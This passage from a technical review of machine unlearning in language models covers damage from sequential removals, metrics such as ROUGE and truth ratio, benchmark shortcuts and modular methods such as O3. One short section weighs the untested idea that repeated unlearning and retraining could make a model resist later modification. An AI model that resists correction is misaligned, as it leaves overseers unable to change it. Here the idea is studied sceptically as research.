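$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta)$$

A model that has partly forgotten the material has more to relearn, so its weights tend to change more, and the method subtracts that larger change.

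Wuerkaixi and colleagues tested their account with five removals in a row on TOFU, using NPO with ordinary training on a retain set. Just before each removal, they measured the probability of the answers the model was about to unlearn and found it well below its original level. They also ran each removal on a fresh copy of the original model, adjusting the learning rates so that both versions forgot roughly equally well, judged by word overlap with the correct answers. The removals in the sequence reduced utility more than those on fresh copies, and the losses grew as the sequence went on.

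This comparison distinguishes cascading degradation from the simple addition of separate harms, but it doesn't show that overshooting was the cause. Both versions ended with similar word overlap, so by that measure unlearning had gone about equally far in both. The probabilities of the answers could still have differed greatly, because word overlap barely changes once the model stops producing an answer.

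TOFU's utility score may also exaggerate the difference because it is a harmonic mean. Suppose it had two components, both at 0.5. Lowering one of them by 0.2 reduces the score by 0.125, and lowering the same one by another 0.2 reduces the score by 0.208. A later removal in a sequence starts with components that earlier removals have already lowered, so the same damage could reduce the score more than it would on a fresh copy.

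The same caution applies to the researchers' main results. In the small model Phi-1.5, NPO with retain training reduced the remaining utility by 8 per cent at the first removal, then by 7, 15, 19 and 40 per cent at the next four. The losses grew even though the researchers halved the learning rate after every removal, so the fifth ran at a sixteenth of the original rate. Whether losses keep growing depends on the method, since with DPO the loss peaked at 19 per cent on the third removal and fell to 1 per cent by the fifth.

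Removing all the material in one run, again matched for word overlap, caused only a mild decline. This is evidence that the amount of material removed is not the main cause. However, the result conflicts with the early experiments cited by Liu and colleagues, in which sequential removal worked better.

Similarity between requests also seems to matter. Wuerkaixi and colleagues alternated between removing BBC news and Harry Potter books. Removing a Harry Potter book reduced utility less when it followed news than when it followed another Harry Potter book. Most methods then deteriorated sharply on the third removal, which was news again. The researchers attribute this to its similarity to the first removal, but a third removal might have done more damage whatever its content.

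### What Proposition 2.1 proves

The paper supports its argument with a proof for a much simpler model. A logistic classifier with weights $\theta$ gives an input $x$ the label 1 with probability $\sigma(\langle x, \theta\rangle)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function used above. The classifier unlearns a dataset $D^f$ and then a related dataset $D^s$, each with $n$ examples, by gradient ascent. (The proposition's wording reverses this order, but the proof uses the order given here.) For comparison, another copy unlearns only $D^s$.

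The proposition assumes that the examples come in pairs with matching labels, and that each example resembles its partner more than it resembles the rest of the other dataset. If $f_i$ is an example in $D^f$ and $s_i$ is its partner in $D^s$, then for every other example $f_j$ in $D^f$

$$|\langle s_i, f_j\rangle| < k\,\langle s_i, f_i\rangle$$

Here $k$ is a positive constant. The proof also requires the inner products between non-partners to be no larger than a constant divided by $n$, so that many small effects can't add up to outweigh the partner's effect. Both copies unlearn $D^s$ with the same learning rate for the same number of steps, $T$. The conclusion is

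$$\|\Delta\theta_{\text{CUL}}\|_{X^\top X} > \|\Delta\theta_{\text{IUL}}\|_{X^\top X} + TC\sqrt{n}$$

The left side is the change made while unlearning $D^s$ after $D^f$, and the first term on the right is the change made while unlearning $D^s$ alone. $C$ is a positive constant that depends on the datasets.

The proof follows the logic of the single-answer example. Unlearning $D^f$ also lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct labels of $D^s$, because lowering confidence on one example lowers it on its partner. The factor $1-p$ is therefore larger at the start of the second removal than it would be in a fresh model. The rest of the proof relies on the claim that the push stays larger at every later step, and sums the differences.

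The direction of the result is sound, but the gap between the two copies can't keep growing with $T$ as stated over long runs. As the answers' probability $p$ falls toward zero, the factor $1-p$ approaches 1 in both copies, so the gap levels off. In the example with starting probabilities of 0.95 and 0.50, it would settle at about 19 units of score.

The proposition also measures only how much the model's scores change on the examples it is supposed to unlearn. The subscript means that a weight change $v$ has size $\|Xv\|$, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs in $D^s$. The proposition includes no retained examples, so it doesn't directly measure utility. Wuerkaixi and colleagues say only that the larger changes may worsen the loss of utility in a language model.

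### Asking a model to forget what it does not know

If trying to remove half-forgotten facts causes trouble, trying to remove facts the model never knew should cause more. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Confess What You Know* because people who ask for deletion usually can't see which facts about them a model has learned. They took 20 of the invented authors in TOFU and divided 15 facts about each into three groups of five. The model learned the first two groups but never saw the third. It also learned facts about the other 180 authors, which it was supposed to keep.

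The researchers then ran gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B twice without a retain term, once on the first group alone and once on the first group plus the unknown facts.

| After 60 steps | Original model | Known facts only | Known and unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted known facts, probability | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Facts about the other invented authors, probability | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |
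| Same facts, word overlap | 0.991 | 0.640 | 0.609 |
| Real authors, probability | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.004 |
| Real authors, word overlap | 0.886 | 0.776 | 0.750 |

Adding the unknown facts hardly improved the forgetting but greatly lowered the probabilities the model gave to facts it should have kept. The model's answers showed much less damage, with word overlap falling by only about 0.03 more than in the first run.

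To find the source of the damage, Kim and colleagues split the change in the retained loss into two parts. If $g_K$, $g_N$ and $g_R$ are the gradients of the model's ordinary loss on the known targets, the unknown targets and the retained facts, and the forget set contains equal numbers of known and unknown targets, a small step of size $\eta$ raises the retained loss by about

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_R \approx \frac{\eta}{2}\langle g_K, g_R\rangle + \frac{\eta}{2}\langle g_N, g_R\rangle$$

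The second term was much larger. Unlearning a fact the model knows can act partly on whatever is specific to that fact. If the model doesn't know the fact, there is nothing specific to remove, so lowering the fact's probability mostly disturbs features it shares with other answers.

The analysis was repeated on three larger forget sets built without access to the training data. The loss on retained facts started at 0.45. It rose by 3.53 with the set in which 91 per cent of the facts had never been taught to the model, by 0.31 with the set in which 68 per cent had not, and by 0.11 with the set in which 54 per cent had not. The sets also differed in wording and size, so the share of untaught facts may not explain the whole difference.

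Repeating a removal poses a problem similar to removing an answer the model never knew. After a successful first removal, the model gives the answer a low probability, so gradient ascent pushes almost as hard as it can even though little is left to remove. Kim and colleagues draw this connection but tested only single removals. The two cases also differ inside the network, which may still store a forgotten answer along with a learned mechanism that suppresses it, but has neither for an unknown answer.

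The second group of known facts, which neither run targeted, complicates the account of half-forgotten targets. When the model unlearned only the first group, the probability of these other facts about the same authors fell to 0.624, hardly lower than the 0.658 for facts about different authors, so forgetting did not spread specifically to facts that shared an author. If the same is true in the sequences that Wuerkaixi and colleagues ran, later TOFU targets may already be half forgotten because of general damage to answers of that style, which would affect retained authors just as much.

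### When a new update disturbs an old removal

Damage can also run backwards, from a new removal to an earlier one. Belieni and colleagues derive a condition for when this happens. Let $\mathcal{L}_i$ be the forget loss of an earlier removal $i$, which falls as the model forgets more, and let $g_i$ be its gradient at the current weights $\theta$. For a small new update $d$, a first-order approximation gives

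$$\mathcal{L}_i(\theta + d) \approx \mathcal{L}_i(\theta) + \langle g_i, d\rangle$$

The new update therefore disturbs the old removal to the extent that it has a component along $g_i$. If its inner product with $g_i$ is positive, the old forget loss rises and some of the knowledge comes back. If the inner product is negative, the update pushes the old removal further than necessary, which can reduce utility. If it is zero, the old removal is unchanged to first order.

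Suppose the model has only two weights, the old gradient is $g_i = (2, 1)$ and the new update is $d = (-0.3, 0.1)$. Their inner product is $-0.6 + 0.1 = -0.5$, so the old forget loss falls by about 0.5, which is further forgetting that nobody requested. The update is the sum of $(-0.2, -0.1)$, which lies along the old gradient and affects the old removal, and $(-0.1, 0.2)$, which is perpendicular to the old gradient and does not.

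In practice, a developer might accept a small disturbance. If the old loss has already drifted by $a_i$ since removal $i$ ended, and the developer tolerates a total drift of $\epsilon_i$ in either direction, the condition becomes

$$-\epsilon_i - a_i \leq \langle g_i, d\rangle \leq \epsilon_i - a_i$$

A perpendicular update leaves $a_i$ unchanged but can't undo drift that has already occurred. The approximation also holds only for small steps, because $g_i$ changes over a whole training run and a direction that was harmless at the start may become harmful.

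The same inner product describes the other kinds of damage when $g_i$ is replaced with a different gradient. The gradient of the loss on retained data gives the harm to utility that Kim and colleagues measured, and the gradient of a future forget loss shows how much of the next target the model will forget before its removal begins. The update also includes the retain term, so training meant to protect harmless knowledge can also restore removed knowledge. This may explain some of the rebounds seen in long sequences of removals.

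### Separate weights, shared effects

Belieni and colleagues argue that having each request change different weights may not prevent interference, because every input still passes through the whole network, so a change to one weight can alter the effect of another.

A product of two weights is enough to show this. Suppose the output for some input is $w_1 w_2$, with $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 3$, so it starts at 6. The first removal lowers $w_1$ to 0.5, which lowers the output to 1.5. A second removal, aimed at something else, changes only $w_2$, from 3 to 9. The output for the original input rises back to 4.5, even though the two removals changed different weights.

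The condition requires the second update to be perpendicular to the gradient of the first objective, but the two updates in this example, $(-1.5, 0)$ and $(0, 6)$, are perpendicular to each other. After the first removal, the output's gradient is $(w_2, w_1) = (3, 0.5)$, which has a nonzero $w_2$ component even though the first removal did not change $w_2$.

Wuerkaixi and colleagues built a method that encourages changes to different weights for different requests. The model lost nearly all its utility when Belieni and colleagues tested the method on TOFU, but not in Wuerkaixi and colleagues' own tests. Neither result cleanly tests strict separation, because the method starts each removal with every weight adjustable and still leaves 30 per cent adjustable at the end, so four requests must share some weights.

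### A damaged reference and a shrinking retain set

NPO weakens its updates on an answer as the answer becomes less likely than it was under a frozen reference model. If the developer makes a new reference before each removal, this weakening starts over. Suppose an earlier removal made an answer ten billion times less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, NPO's weight on that answer is about 0.18 if the reference is the original model. If the reference is the already unlearned model, the weight returns to 1, and a repeated request to remove the answer starts with full-strength updates.

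Yuan and colleagues tested whether the moving reference explained NPO's rapid collapse over ten small removals. When they kept the original model as the reference throughout, utility remained stable. Since they changed only the reference, this is good evidence that the moving reference caused the collapse. However, this remedy requires the developer to keep a copy of the model that still contains everything people have asked to delete. It also wouldn't help with facts the model never knew, since their probabilities start at the reference level in either case.

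RMU's retain term also becomes weaker if the frozen copy it uses as a reference is replaced before each removal. For example, each removal might leave the representation of an ordinary text 0.1 away from the frozen copy's. If that copy is always the original model, the total shift after ten removals is still 0.1. If each removal uses a new copy of the current model, the shifts can add up to 1.0.

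A new reference also makes it impossible to tell from NPO's loss whether an old removal still holds. The loss depends on the ratio of current to reference probabilities, so if the current model is its own reference, the loss is $(2/\beta)\log 2$ whatever the model has forgotten. Belieni and colleagues therefore require each old objective to keep its original reference.

The retain set can change over a sequence as well. In the TOFU sequence in which Yuan and colleagues removed the most authors, it shrank from 3,600 questions at the first removal to 400 at the ninth. They speculate that this made their own method's retain term switch itself off, which would explain the late loss of general knowledge. That term compares the probability of the correct answer, $y$, with the probability of a refusal, $y'$, and its gradient has the weight

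$$W = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_\theta(y'|x)\right)^\beta}$$

With few questions left, the model can easily learn to prefer every correct answer by a wide margin. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the correct answer is a million times likelier than the refusal, $W$ is about 0.20. If it is $10^{20}$ times likelier, $W$ is about 0.01, and the term does little to prevent changes elsewhere in the model. This explanation fits the benefit of adding unrelated instructions to the retain set, but so does a simpler one, that the added texts protected general knowledge directly.

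Ordinary training on a retain set should weaken in the same way, because its gradient is proportional to $1-p$ and vanishes once the model has memorised the answers. The loss on a small retain set could therefore stay low while damage to everything outside it grows.

### Whether models come to resist modification

Barez and colleagues suggest that repeated cycles of unlearning and retraining may make a model resistant to later changes, but they give the idea only one sentence and cite no experiment for it.

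Some results that look like resistance have other explanations. Rao and colleagues saw resistance to risky financial advice, but it disappeared once they matched the lengths of the answers. After Xu and colleagues put a model through 100 removals at a high learning rate, it barely responded to further training, but by then it could answer almost nothing. Gao and colleagues found that the model's accuracy on removed authors rose as requests accumulated, which could mean that later removals met resistance or that earlier ones had been reversed.

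The results for Phi-1.5 were the opposite. Under NPO with retain training, the fifth removal used a sixteenth of the first's learning rate but left slightly less word overlap with the forbidden answers, 0.32 compared with 0.38. The model seems to have become easier to change, as the account of half-forgotten targets predicts. But this sequence included no retraining on removed material between requests, so it doesn't test the cycles that Barez and colleagues had in mind. A direct test would put a model through such cycles, apply the same new removal to it and to the original model, and compare how much training each needed to forget the material while keeping its other abilities.

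## How side effects are measured and what standard tests miss

Most unlearning studies rely on a few simple scores. An accuracy score can't show whether a model has lost knowledge or is reacting to a trigger word, or whether earlier removals made the damage worse.

### The common scores

Multiple-choice accuracy records only which option the model ranks first. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.90 before unlearning and 0.40 afterwards, with 0.20 on each of the other three. Its accuracy is unchanged, although it is much less certain. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) points out that the score also depends heavily on the quality of the wrong options.

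Researchers also have to decide what counts as the model's choice. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, compare two rules. Let $q$ be a question with possible answers $a_1$ to $a_4$, and let $p$ be a prompt that lists them after the question with the letters A to D. The rules are

$$\text{letter: } \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \pi_\theta(\ell|p), \qquad \text{text: } \arg\max_{i} \frac{1}{|a_i|}\log \pi_\theta(a_i|q)$$

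The letter rule picks the most probable answer letter, while the text rule picks the answer whose wording has the highest average log-probability per token. The two rules can give different results for the same model. When Feng and colleagues briefly retrained models that had unlearned WMDP biology, accuracy tended to return to its original level under the letter rule but not under the text rule, particularly after NPO.

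Similarity scores compare a generated answer with a reference answer. The usual one, ROUGE, measures word overlap, so it can give a high score to a false answer and a low score to a correct answer in different words. For example, if the reference is "She was born in Lyon in 1970", the false answer "She was born in Turin in 1970" matches six of its seven words. For that reason, Li and colleagues, in their work on the squeezing effect, had a judge model rate forgetting from 0 to 5 instead.

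A judge model can recognise a reworded answer, which makes it the best of the three for open questions, though it also makes mistakes. A low accuracy score may mean a refusal, a fluent falsehood or gibberish, and these point to different side effects. To tell them apart, the judge has to rate fluency and refusal separately.

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested how well 12 scores detect knowledge in a model. They trained 30 small Llama models on the TOFU facts that are normally removed, and 30 others on similar data without those facts. They then calculated each score's AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random model with the knowledge scores higher than a random model without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. ROUGE reached 0.79, and the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of true and false answers, reached 0.95. Extraction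 strength, which reflects how much of an answer the model must see to complete the rest exactly, reached 0.92. Extraction strength ranked first overall when the researchers also considered how stable each score was under further changes to the model.

These results cover only the removed facts, so they don't show how well the same scores detect damage to harmless ones. Dorna and colleagues also measure excessive forgetting. On a combined scale where a higher score means less sign of the removed facts, a model that had never learned them scored 0.31, and a model unlearned with GradDiff scored 0.97.

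### Small changes to the benchmarks

In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82 per cent tested forgetting and retention with separate sets of questions. A method can pass such a test by learning to tell the two sets apart.

One test put two TOFU questions in the same prompt, one about an author the model should have forgotten and one about an author it should remember. A model retrained without the first author made up an answer to the first question and got the second right. A model trained to refuse replied only, "I'm not sure I can help with that." ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions, answered both correctly in one example but usually refused both. Pairing the questions hardly affected the answers of a model unlearned with gradient ascent, but those answers were already worse.

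The refusals resemble a spurious association, since the model could answer the harmless question when it was asked alone. However, the prompt also contained something the model was supposed to withhold. The model refused too much of the prompt, which is less strange than failing because of a harmless word.

Thaker and colleagues tested WMDP models with a harmless word, "SARS-CoV-2", and Huu-Tien and colleagues later adopted the test. The original test excluded MMLU questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the virus name might be a valid answer. RMU's accuracy dropped by 28 per cent to near chance, while the original Zephyr model's accuracy generally improved. Huu-Tien and colleagues found a drop of only 9.5 points with the same method and base model, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the details of the run.

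Thaker and colleagues also showed that a method could score almost perfectly on TOFU without any unlearning. They wrote a filter that searched each question and answer for the names of the forgotten authors and returned a refusal if it found any. It blocked at least 99.7 per cent of the forget-set questions and none of the others. The filter would also block a harmless question about someone with the same name, but TOFU has no such questions.

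ECO's classifier relied on a different shortcut on WMDP. The testing software adds a line naming the subject of each question, and many of the harmless subjects have "college" in their names. Without that line, the classifier was right only 37 per cent of the time.

Testing with substitutes for the removed texts can also expose weak forgetting. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) tested the unlearning methods NPO and RMU with generated texts that stood in for the originals. By the usual measures, the models had forgotten these substitutes less well than the texts used in training.

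### Tests that understate success

Thaker and colleagues were mainly concerned with tests that make unlearning look better than it is. Feng and colleagues argue that tests can also make it look worse than it is. Brief retraining, a common way to look for hidden knowledge, may itself teach the model something that helps it answer.

Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have learned anything about TOFU's invented authors. Training it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of the facts significantly raised its accuracy on held-out questions, even though these should have required separate knowledge. The questions apparently share patterns that make the answers easier to guess. An unlearned model could improve in the same way without having kept any of the removed facts.

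This doesn't explain every recovery. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which RMU reduced a model's WMDP biology accuracy to 29.9 per cent. Training on five retain-set samples raised it to 62.4 per cent, close to the original 64.4. The model could hardly have learned that much biology from five samples, so it probably still had most of the knowledge.

A never-taught model, which Kaleem also used for comparison, makes it possible to separate the two explanations. Dorna and colleagues train it and the unlearned model on the same forget-set material and compare their gains:

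$$r = \frac{\text{gain of the never-taught model}}{\text{gain of the unlearned model}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the unlearned model learns the facts no faster than a model that never had them. The overall ratio, measured with ROUGE, was 0.48, so the unlearned models typically gained about twice as much as models that never had the facts.

Prompts can also add information. One type of test searches for a 100-token string that restores the removed answers when placed before each question. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits, roughly what they estimate is needed to encode enough answers for 55 per cent accuracy on WMDP biology. This capacity doesn't prove that the string contains the answers, especially since the search uses fewer than ten questions. Their comparison of formats is more convincing. With such a string, accuracy was 53.9 per cent by the letter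 rule but only 26.3 per cent when the model had to write out its answer, so the string may have helped the model choose letters without bringing back much usable knowledge.

### Searching for unexpected changes

All these tests use questions chosen in advance. Two newer tools instead compare the original and unlearned models on general material to find any differences.

Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, compare internal representations. They run about 200 million tokens of ordinary text through both models and record the representations at layer 14. If $a^{(b)}$ comes from the original model and $a^{(u)}$ from the unlearned one, their tool, MNEME, computes

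$$z = \text{TopK}\left(\Psi([a^{(b)}; a^{(u)}])\right), \qquad \hat{a}^{(b)} = z D^{(b)}, \qquad \hat{a}^{(u)} = z D^{(u)}$$

The encoder $\Psi$ turns each pair of representations into a list of roughly 100,000 features, and TopK sets all but the strongest to zero. The matrices $D^{(b)}$ and $D^{(u)}$ then reconstruct the two representations from the same features. A feature with large values in only one matrix corresponds to something that only one of the models represents. A language model describes the texts that activate each feature most strongly and assigns a subject label.

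For the WMDP case study, Kassem and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They then checked MNEME's labels against the MMLU subjects that unlearning had affected. MNEME's accuracy was 98 per cent for Zephyr, 96 for the small Llama and 92 for the larger one. Choosing subjects at random gave 47 per cent. Asking GPT-4o to guess which subjects would suffer also did much worse than MNEME. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 95 per cent, slightly below two of these figures.)

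This result is hard to judge because the case study doesn't report false alarms. In another of the paper's tests, on a model trained to write insecure code, random guessing had a precision of 100 per cent, which would normally mean that every subject on the list was affected. If the WMDP list was similar, a tool that named every subject would have scored 100 per cent.

MNEME also requires access to the model's internals, and Kassem and colleagues acknowledge that it finds correlations, not causes. A feature that appears only after unlearning could indicate a spurious association. But the case study checked only which subjects had changed, and either lost knowledge or a new trigger could lower a subject's score.

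*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares written replies instead. The researchers group prompts by topic and collect replies from both models. For each group, a language model sees about 20 pairs of replies and proposes a hypothesis about how the models differ. A second language model then receives the hypothesis and new replies, without labels showing which model wrote them, and scores how well each reply fits the description of one model or the other. The researchers keep a hypothesis only if these scores separate the models better than chance, after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

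One study compared Llama-2-7B with the version from which Eldan and Russinovich had removed Harry Potter, testing hypotheses about how the two models differed. None of 135 hypotheses survived on prompts about personality and values. About 10 of 50 survived on prompts to complete statements about named people and other entities. The unlearned model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong, for example by assigning someone the wrong profession. These failures were on topics other than Harry Potter, so a test about the novels would have missed them.

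The best hypothesis had an AUC of 0.644, meaning that, given one reply from each model, the second language model would rank them correctly about 64 per cent of the time. Pope and colleagues call the effect mild. For comparison, hypotheses about a model retrained to reason step by step averaged 0.70 to 0.74, and those about a deliberately added personality averaged 0.94.

A small average decline can still include severe failures. If 29 per cent of the unlearned model's replies were unmistakably worse and the rest were indistinguishable from the original's, the AUC would also be about 0.644. If a trigger word ruined only one reply in a hundred, the AUC would be 0.505, and the method would almost certainly not detect the problem.

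In the same study, Pope and colleagues changed ten facts in Llama-3-8B, one after another, with a model-editing method. A conventional test based on "Yes" or "No" answers showed almost no change, but the edited model's free text often drifted into politics involving Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, even when the prompt was about an entertainer. One of the edits had involved Tirana, the Albanian capital. This looks like a spurious association, although it came from editing, not unlearning. Pope and colleagues compared only the original model with the model after all ten edits, so the drift may have built up gradually or come from a single edit.

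### Damage next to the target

RippleBench and the search for knowledge holes check the model's answers for damage to its knowledge of closely related subjects. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) also examines how the model's weights respond to three kinds of text: the forget set, adjacent material that the model should keep, and generic text from Wikipedia.

Their main measure starts with the sensitivity of the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ to each weight $\theta_i$, averaged over a set of texts $C$:

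$$F_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2, \qquad \Delta(C) = \frac{\|F(C;\theta) - F(C;\theta')\|}{\|F(C;\theta)\|} \times 100\%$$

Here $\theta'$ stands for the weights after unlearning. A large $\Delta(C)$ means the model now depends on its weights differently when it processes those texts. The adjacency gap is $\Delta$ for the forget set minus $\Delta$ for the adjacent texts, and it should be clearly positive.

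Ataee and Triantafillou sort the results into four classes, according to whether an update does almost nothing, changes the target most, changes adjacent material at least as much as the target, or disrupts everything. The table shows some of the results for 12 methods on WMDP with Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns give the percentage of its original accuracy that each model lost.

| Method | Internal shift, target (%) | Internal shift, adjacent (%) | Internal shift, generic (%) | Accuracy lost, target (%) | Accuracy lost, adjacent (%) |
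|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSV | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.23 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| RMU | 7.05 | 6.04 | 0.24 | 48.4 | 27.9 |
| NPO | 6.06 | 12.24 | 1.85 | 29.4 | 16.4 |
| DPO | 7.60 | 17.82 | 0.22 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17 | 6.86 | 15.26 | 55.1 | 57.4 |

DPO changed the model's internal response to adjacent material more than twice as much as its response to the target, but accuracy on adjacent questions fell by only 6.6 per cent. Across all 12 methods, the gap between the two internal changes had almost no correlation with the corresponding gap in accuracy ($r = -0.13$). Ataee and Triantafillou therefore suggest using the internal gap to choose models for further testing, and do not claim that it predicts visible damage.

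Perplexity measurements suggest that DPO did real damage that multiple-choice questions missed. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to the model, and on adjacent texts it rose by a factor of about $10^{28}$. A model that guessed evenly among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 128,000. To exceed that by so much, the DPO model must have assigned almost no probability to many of the correct words, which is suppression rather than ignorance. It could still choose correctly among four short options.

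The class boundaries are less certain. RMU was the only method in the table that changed the target more than adjacent material, but the confidence intervals for the two shifts overlap. RMU also fell into different classes in other models. It had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B, and in Zephyr it changed adjacent material at least as much as the target. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that nobody knows where the knowledge is stored in the weights, so the measurements can't be checked against a known answer.

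A developer may be able to tell before unlearning which adjacent material to test. *PreUnlearn* (2026) found that similarity between the forget set and the test material, including similar vocabulary, best predicted damage. The finding held for gradient ascent, NPO and one other method, with damage measured mainly by perplexity. It may not apply to RMU, which the study did not include.

### Returning to what the model knew before

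If a model has learned false information, removing it should restore what the model knew before. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024), in *RESTOR*, tested this with 1,051 facts about 50 famous people. Llama-3-8B originally got 65.8 per cent of them right. The researchers then trained the model on 3,000 passages containing false versions of the facts, such as a wrong birthplace for Nelson Mandela, and used unlearning methods to remove the passages. None of the methods had access to the correct facts.

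Mixing unrelated true statements into the passages made the corruption more effective. With four such statements for every five false ones, accuracy fell to 45.7 per cent. The next table shows what unlearning did to this model. The middle columns cover questions that the original model answered correctly and the corrupted model did not. The last column covers questions that both answered correctly. The KL method pushes the model's predictions on the passages away from those of the corrupted model.

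| Method | Overall accuracy (%) | Correct answer restored (%) | New wrong answer (%) | False answer kept (%) | Surviving answer lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 63.4 | 73.4 | 20.2 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| KL | 42.0 | 39.2 | 49.7 | 11.1 | 26.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 35.3 | 21.3 | 66.3 | 12.4 | 32.1 |

Gradient ascent removed almost 88 per cent of the planted falsehoods, but it usually replaced them with other errors and damaged a third of the facts that had survived the corruption. It would still have scored well on a test that checked only for the planted falsehoods. The model's probabilities had moved towards other plausible answers instead of back to the true one. NPO's success fits the squeezing effect if the true answer was the model's second most likely answer.

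NPO restored knowledge best where the original model had been strong, such as on people's citizenship, and mostly failed on causes of death and awards. In a harsher test, Rezaei and colleagues took passages about other people and replaced their names with those of five of the famous people. Accuracy on these five dropped from 67.3 to 30.9 per cent, and no method raised it above 32.4.

The main experiment may make restoration look easier than it would be in practice. Training on false data and unlearning changed the same small set of added weights, while the original weights stayed fixed. Bad data in ordinary training would affect weights throughout the model.

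### Separating the causes in a sequence

*RESTOR* compares results directly with the original model. After a sequence of removals, damage can have several causes, and each needs its own comparison. Suppose a model scores 60 per cent on harmless questions before unlearning and 50 per cent after removal A followed by removal B. The figures below are invented to show how the comparisons work.

| Model to compare | Accuracy (%) | What it isolates |
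|---|---|---|
| A alone, on a fresh copy | 58 | The separate cost of A |
| B alone, on a fresh copy | 57 | The separate cost of B |
| A and B together in one run | 54 | The cost of removing this much material at once |
| Harmless fine-tuning of the same length | 59 | The cost of further training |
| Trained without either set of material | 59 | The loss that ideal removal would cause |

The separate removals cost 2 and 3 points, so simple addition predicts a loss of 5. If $U$ is accuracy on the harmless questions and the subscripts show what has been removed, the extra loss is

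$$(U_0 - U_{A,B}) - (U_0 - U_A) - (U_0 - U_B) = U_A + U_B - U_0 - U_{A,B}$$

which is 5 points here. That is cascading degradation. Removing A and B together costs 6 points, so only 1 of the extra 5 comes from combining the material. The other 4 come from doing the removals in sequence.

These comparisons are fair only if every version forgets A and B equally well. Otherwise, unlearning them in sequence may do more harm simply because it makes the model forget more. Wuerkaixi and colleagues matched their versions only by word overlap. A better comparison would match them on several measures, including answer probabilities, and repeat each run with different random seeds, since the damage in the search for knowledge holes varied widely between runs.

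For the harmless fine-tuning, the developer replaces each forget set with unrelated text and trains on it normally, keeping the number of steps, the learning rate and the retain set the same. If this model also loses 10 points, the likely cause is long training on a narrow set of texts rather than unlearning. The 1-point loss in the example rules out this explanation.

Comparing the unlearned model with the model trained without the material shows how much of the loss is a fault of the unlearning. In the example, even ideal removal would account for 1 of the 10 points lost. The Phi-1.5 example shows why the model trained without the material is also a useful baseline for retraining tests.

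### Pairing questions to find triggers

None of these comparisons shows whether the lost points came from missing knowledge or from new triggers. For that, the evaluator needs the same harmless question with and without the suspected word. Let $A_0$ be the original model's accuracy and $A_k$ its accuracy after $k$ removals, on questions $q$ and on the same questions with a word $w$ added. The trigger effect is

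$$T_k = \left[A_k(q) - A_k(q{+}w)\right] - \left[A_0(q) - A_0(q{+}w)\right]$$

The second bracket removes any effect the word had on the original model. Huu-Tien and colleagues' figures for RMU in Zephyr give a trigger effect of 10.9 points for the virus name, while accuracy on the ordinary questions fell by only 1.6 points. Testing only the altered questions would have combined the two losses, and testing only the ordinary questions would have missed most of the damage.

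Average accuracy on ordinary questions is an especially poor way to find rare triggers. If a word appears in only one of 200 questions, getting that question wrong lowers accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

The evaluator should also try a control word, such as the name of a mineral, that is about as rare as the suspected trigger but does not occur in the forget set, because unlearning may have made the model easier to distract in general. If the mineral's name does as much harm as the virus's name, the model has become fragile but has not formed a link to the virus.

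When a model undergoes several removals in sequence, words from later forget sets can serve as controls. Before the third removal, the evaluator can test words from all three forget sets. If words from the third set cause failures only after the third removal, that removal probably created the trigger. If words from the first set cause more failures after the second and third removals, an old trigger is getting stronger.

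## Ways to limit the damage from repeated removal

The work on knowledge holes found that retraining a model on the harmless questions it has started to get wrong does not reliably repair it. Methods for repeated removal mostly try to prevent the damage instead. Their designers usually report forgetting and utility after each request as averages, which can hide new trigger words. Researchers have tested random noise augmentation and broader retain sets directly against trigger words, but only after a single removal.

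### Keeping removals in a separate module

Gao and colleagues leave the original weights alone. Their method, O3, adds a small trainable module called a low-rank adapter and a detector that controls how strongly the adapter acts. Where the original model computes $W\mathbf{h}$ from an input $\mathbf{h}$, the extended model computes

$$\mathbf{h}' = W\mathbf{h} + s\,AB\mathbf{h}$$

$W$ is a large matrix of frozen weights, $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices with far fewer numbers, and $s$ is a strength that depends on the detector's score.

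O3 uses an adapter and a detector. For each removal request, the developer trains the adapter to give random answers or refusals to the forget-set questions, and trains the detector to recognise similar texts. When a user asks a question, the detector measures how closely it resembles the removed material, and O3 applies the adapter more strongly if the match is close. Unrelated questions are effectively answered by the original model. O3 needs no retain set, which helps developers who no longer have the original training data.

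A single adapter serves all requests. To keep them apart, Gao and colleagues penalise overlap between the adapter's current directions and those it had after the previous request:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Orth}} = \left\| (A^{t-1})^\top A^{t} \right\|^2$$

This penalty separates what the removals add to a layer's output, but questions about material removed earlier can still activate the newest changes. Because the new $A^t$ starts as a copy of $A^{t-1}$ and then replaces it, making the two fully perpendicular would undo the earlier removal. Gao and colleagues give the penalty a small weight of 0.1, so the separation is probably partial.

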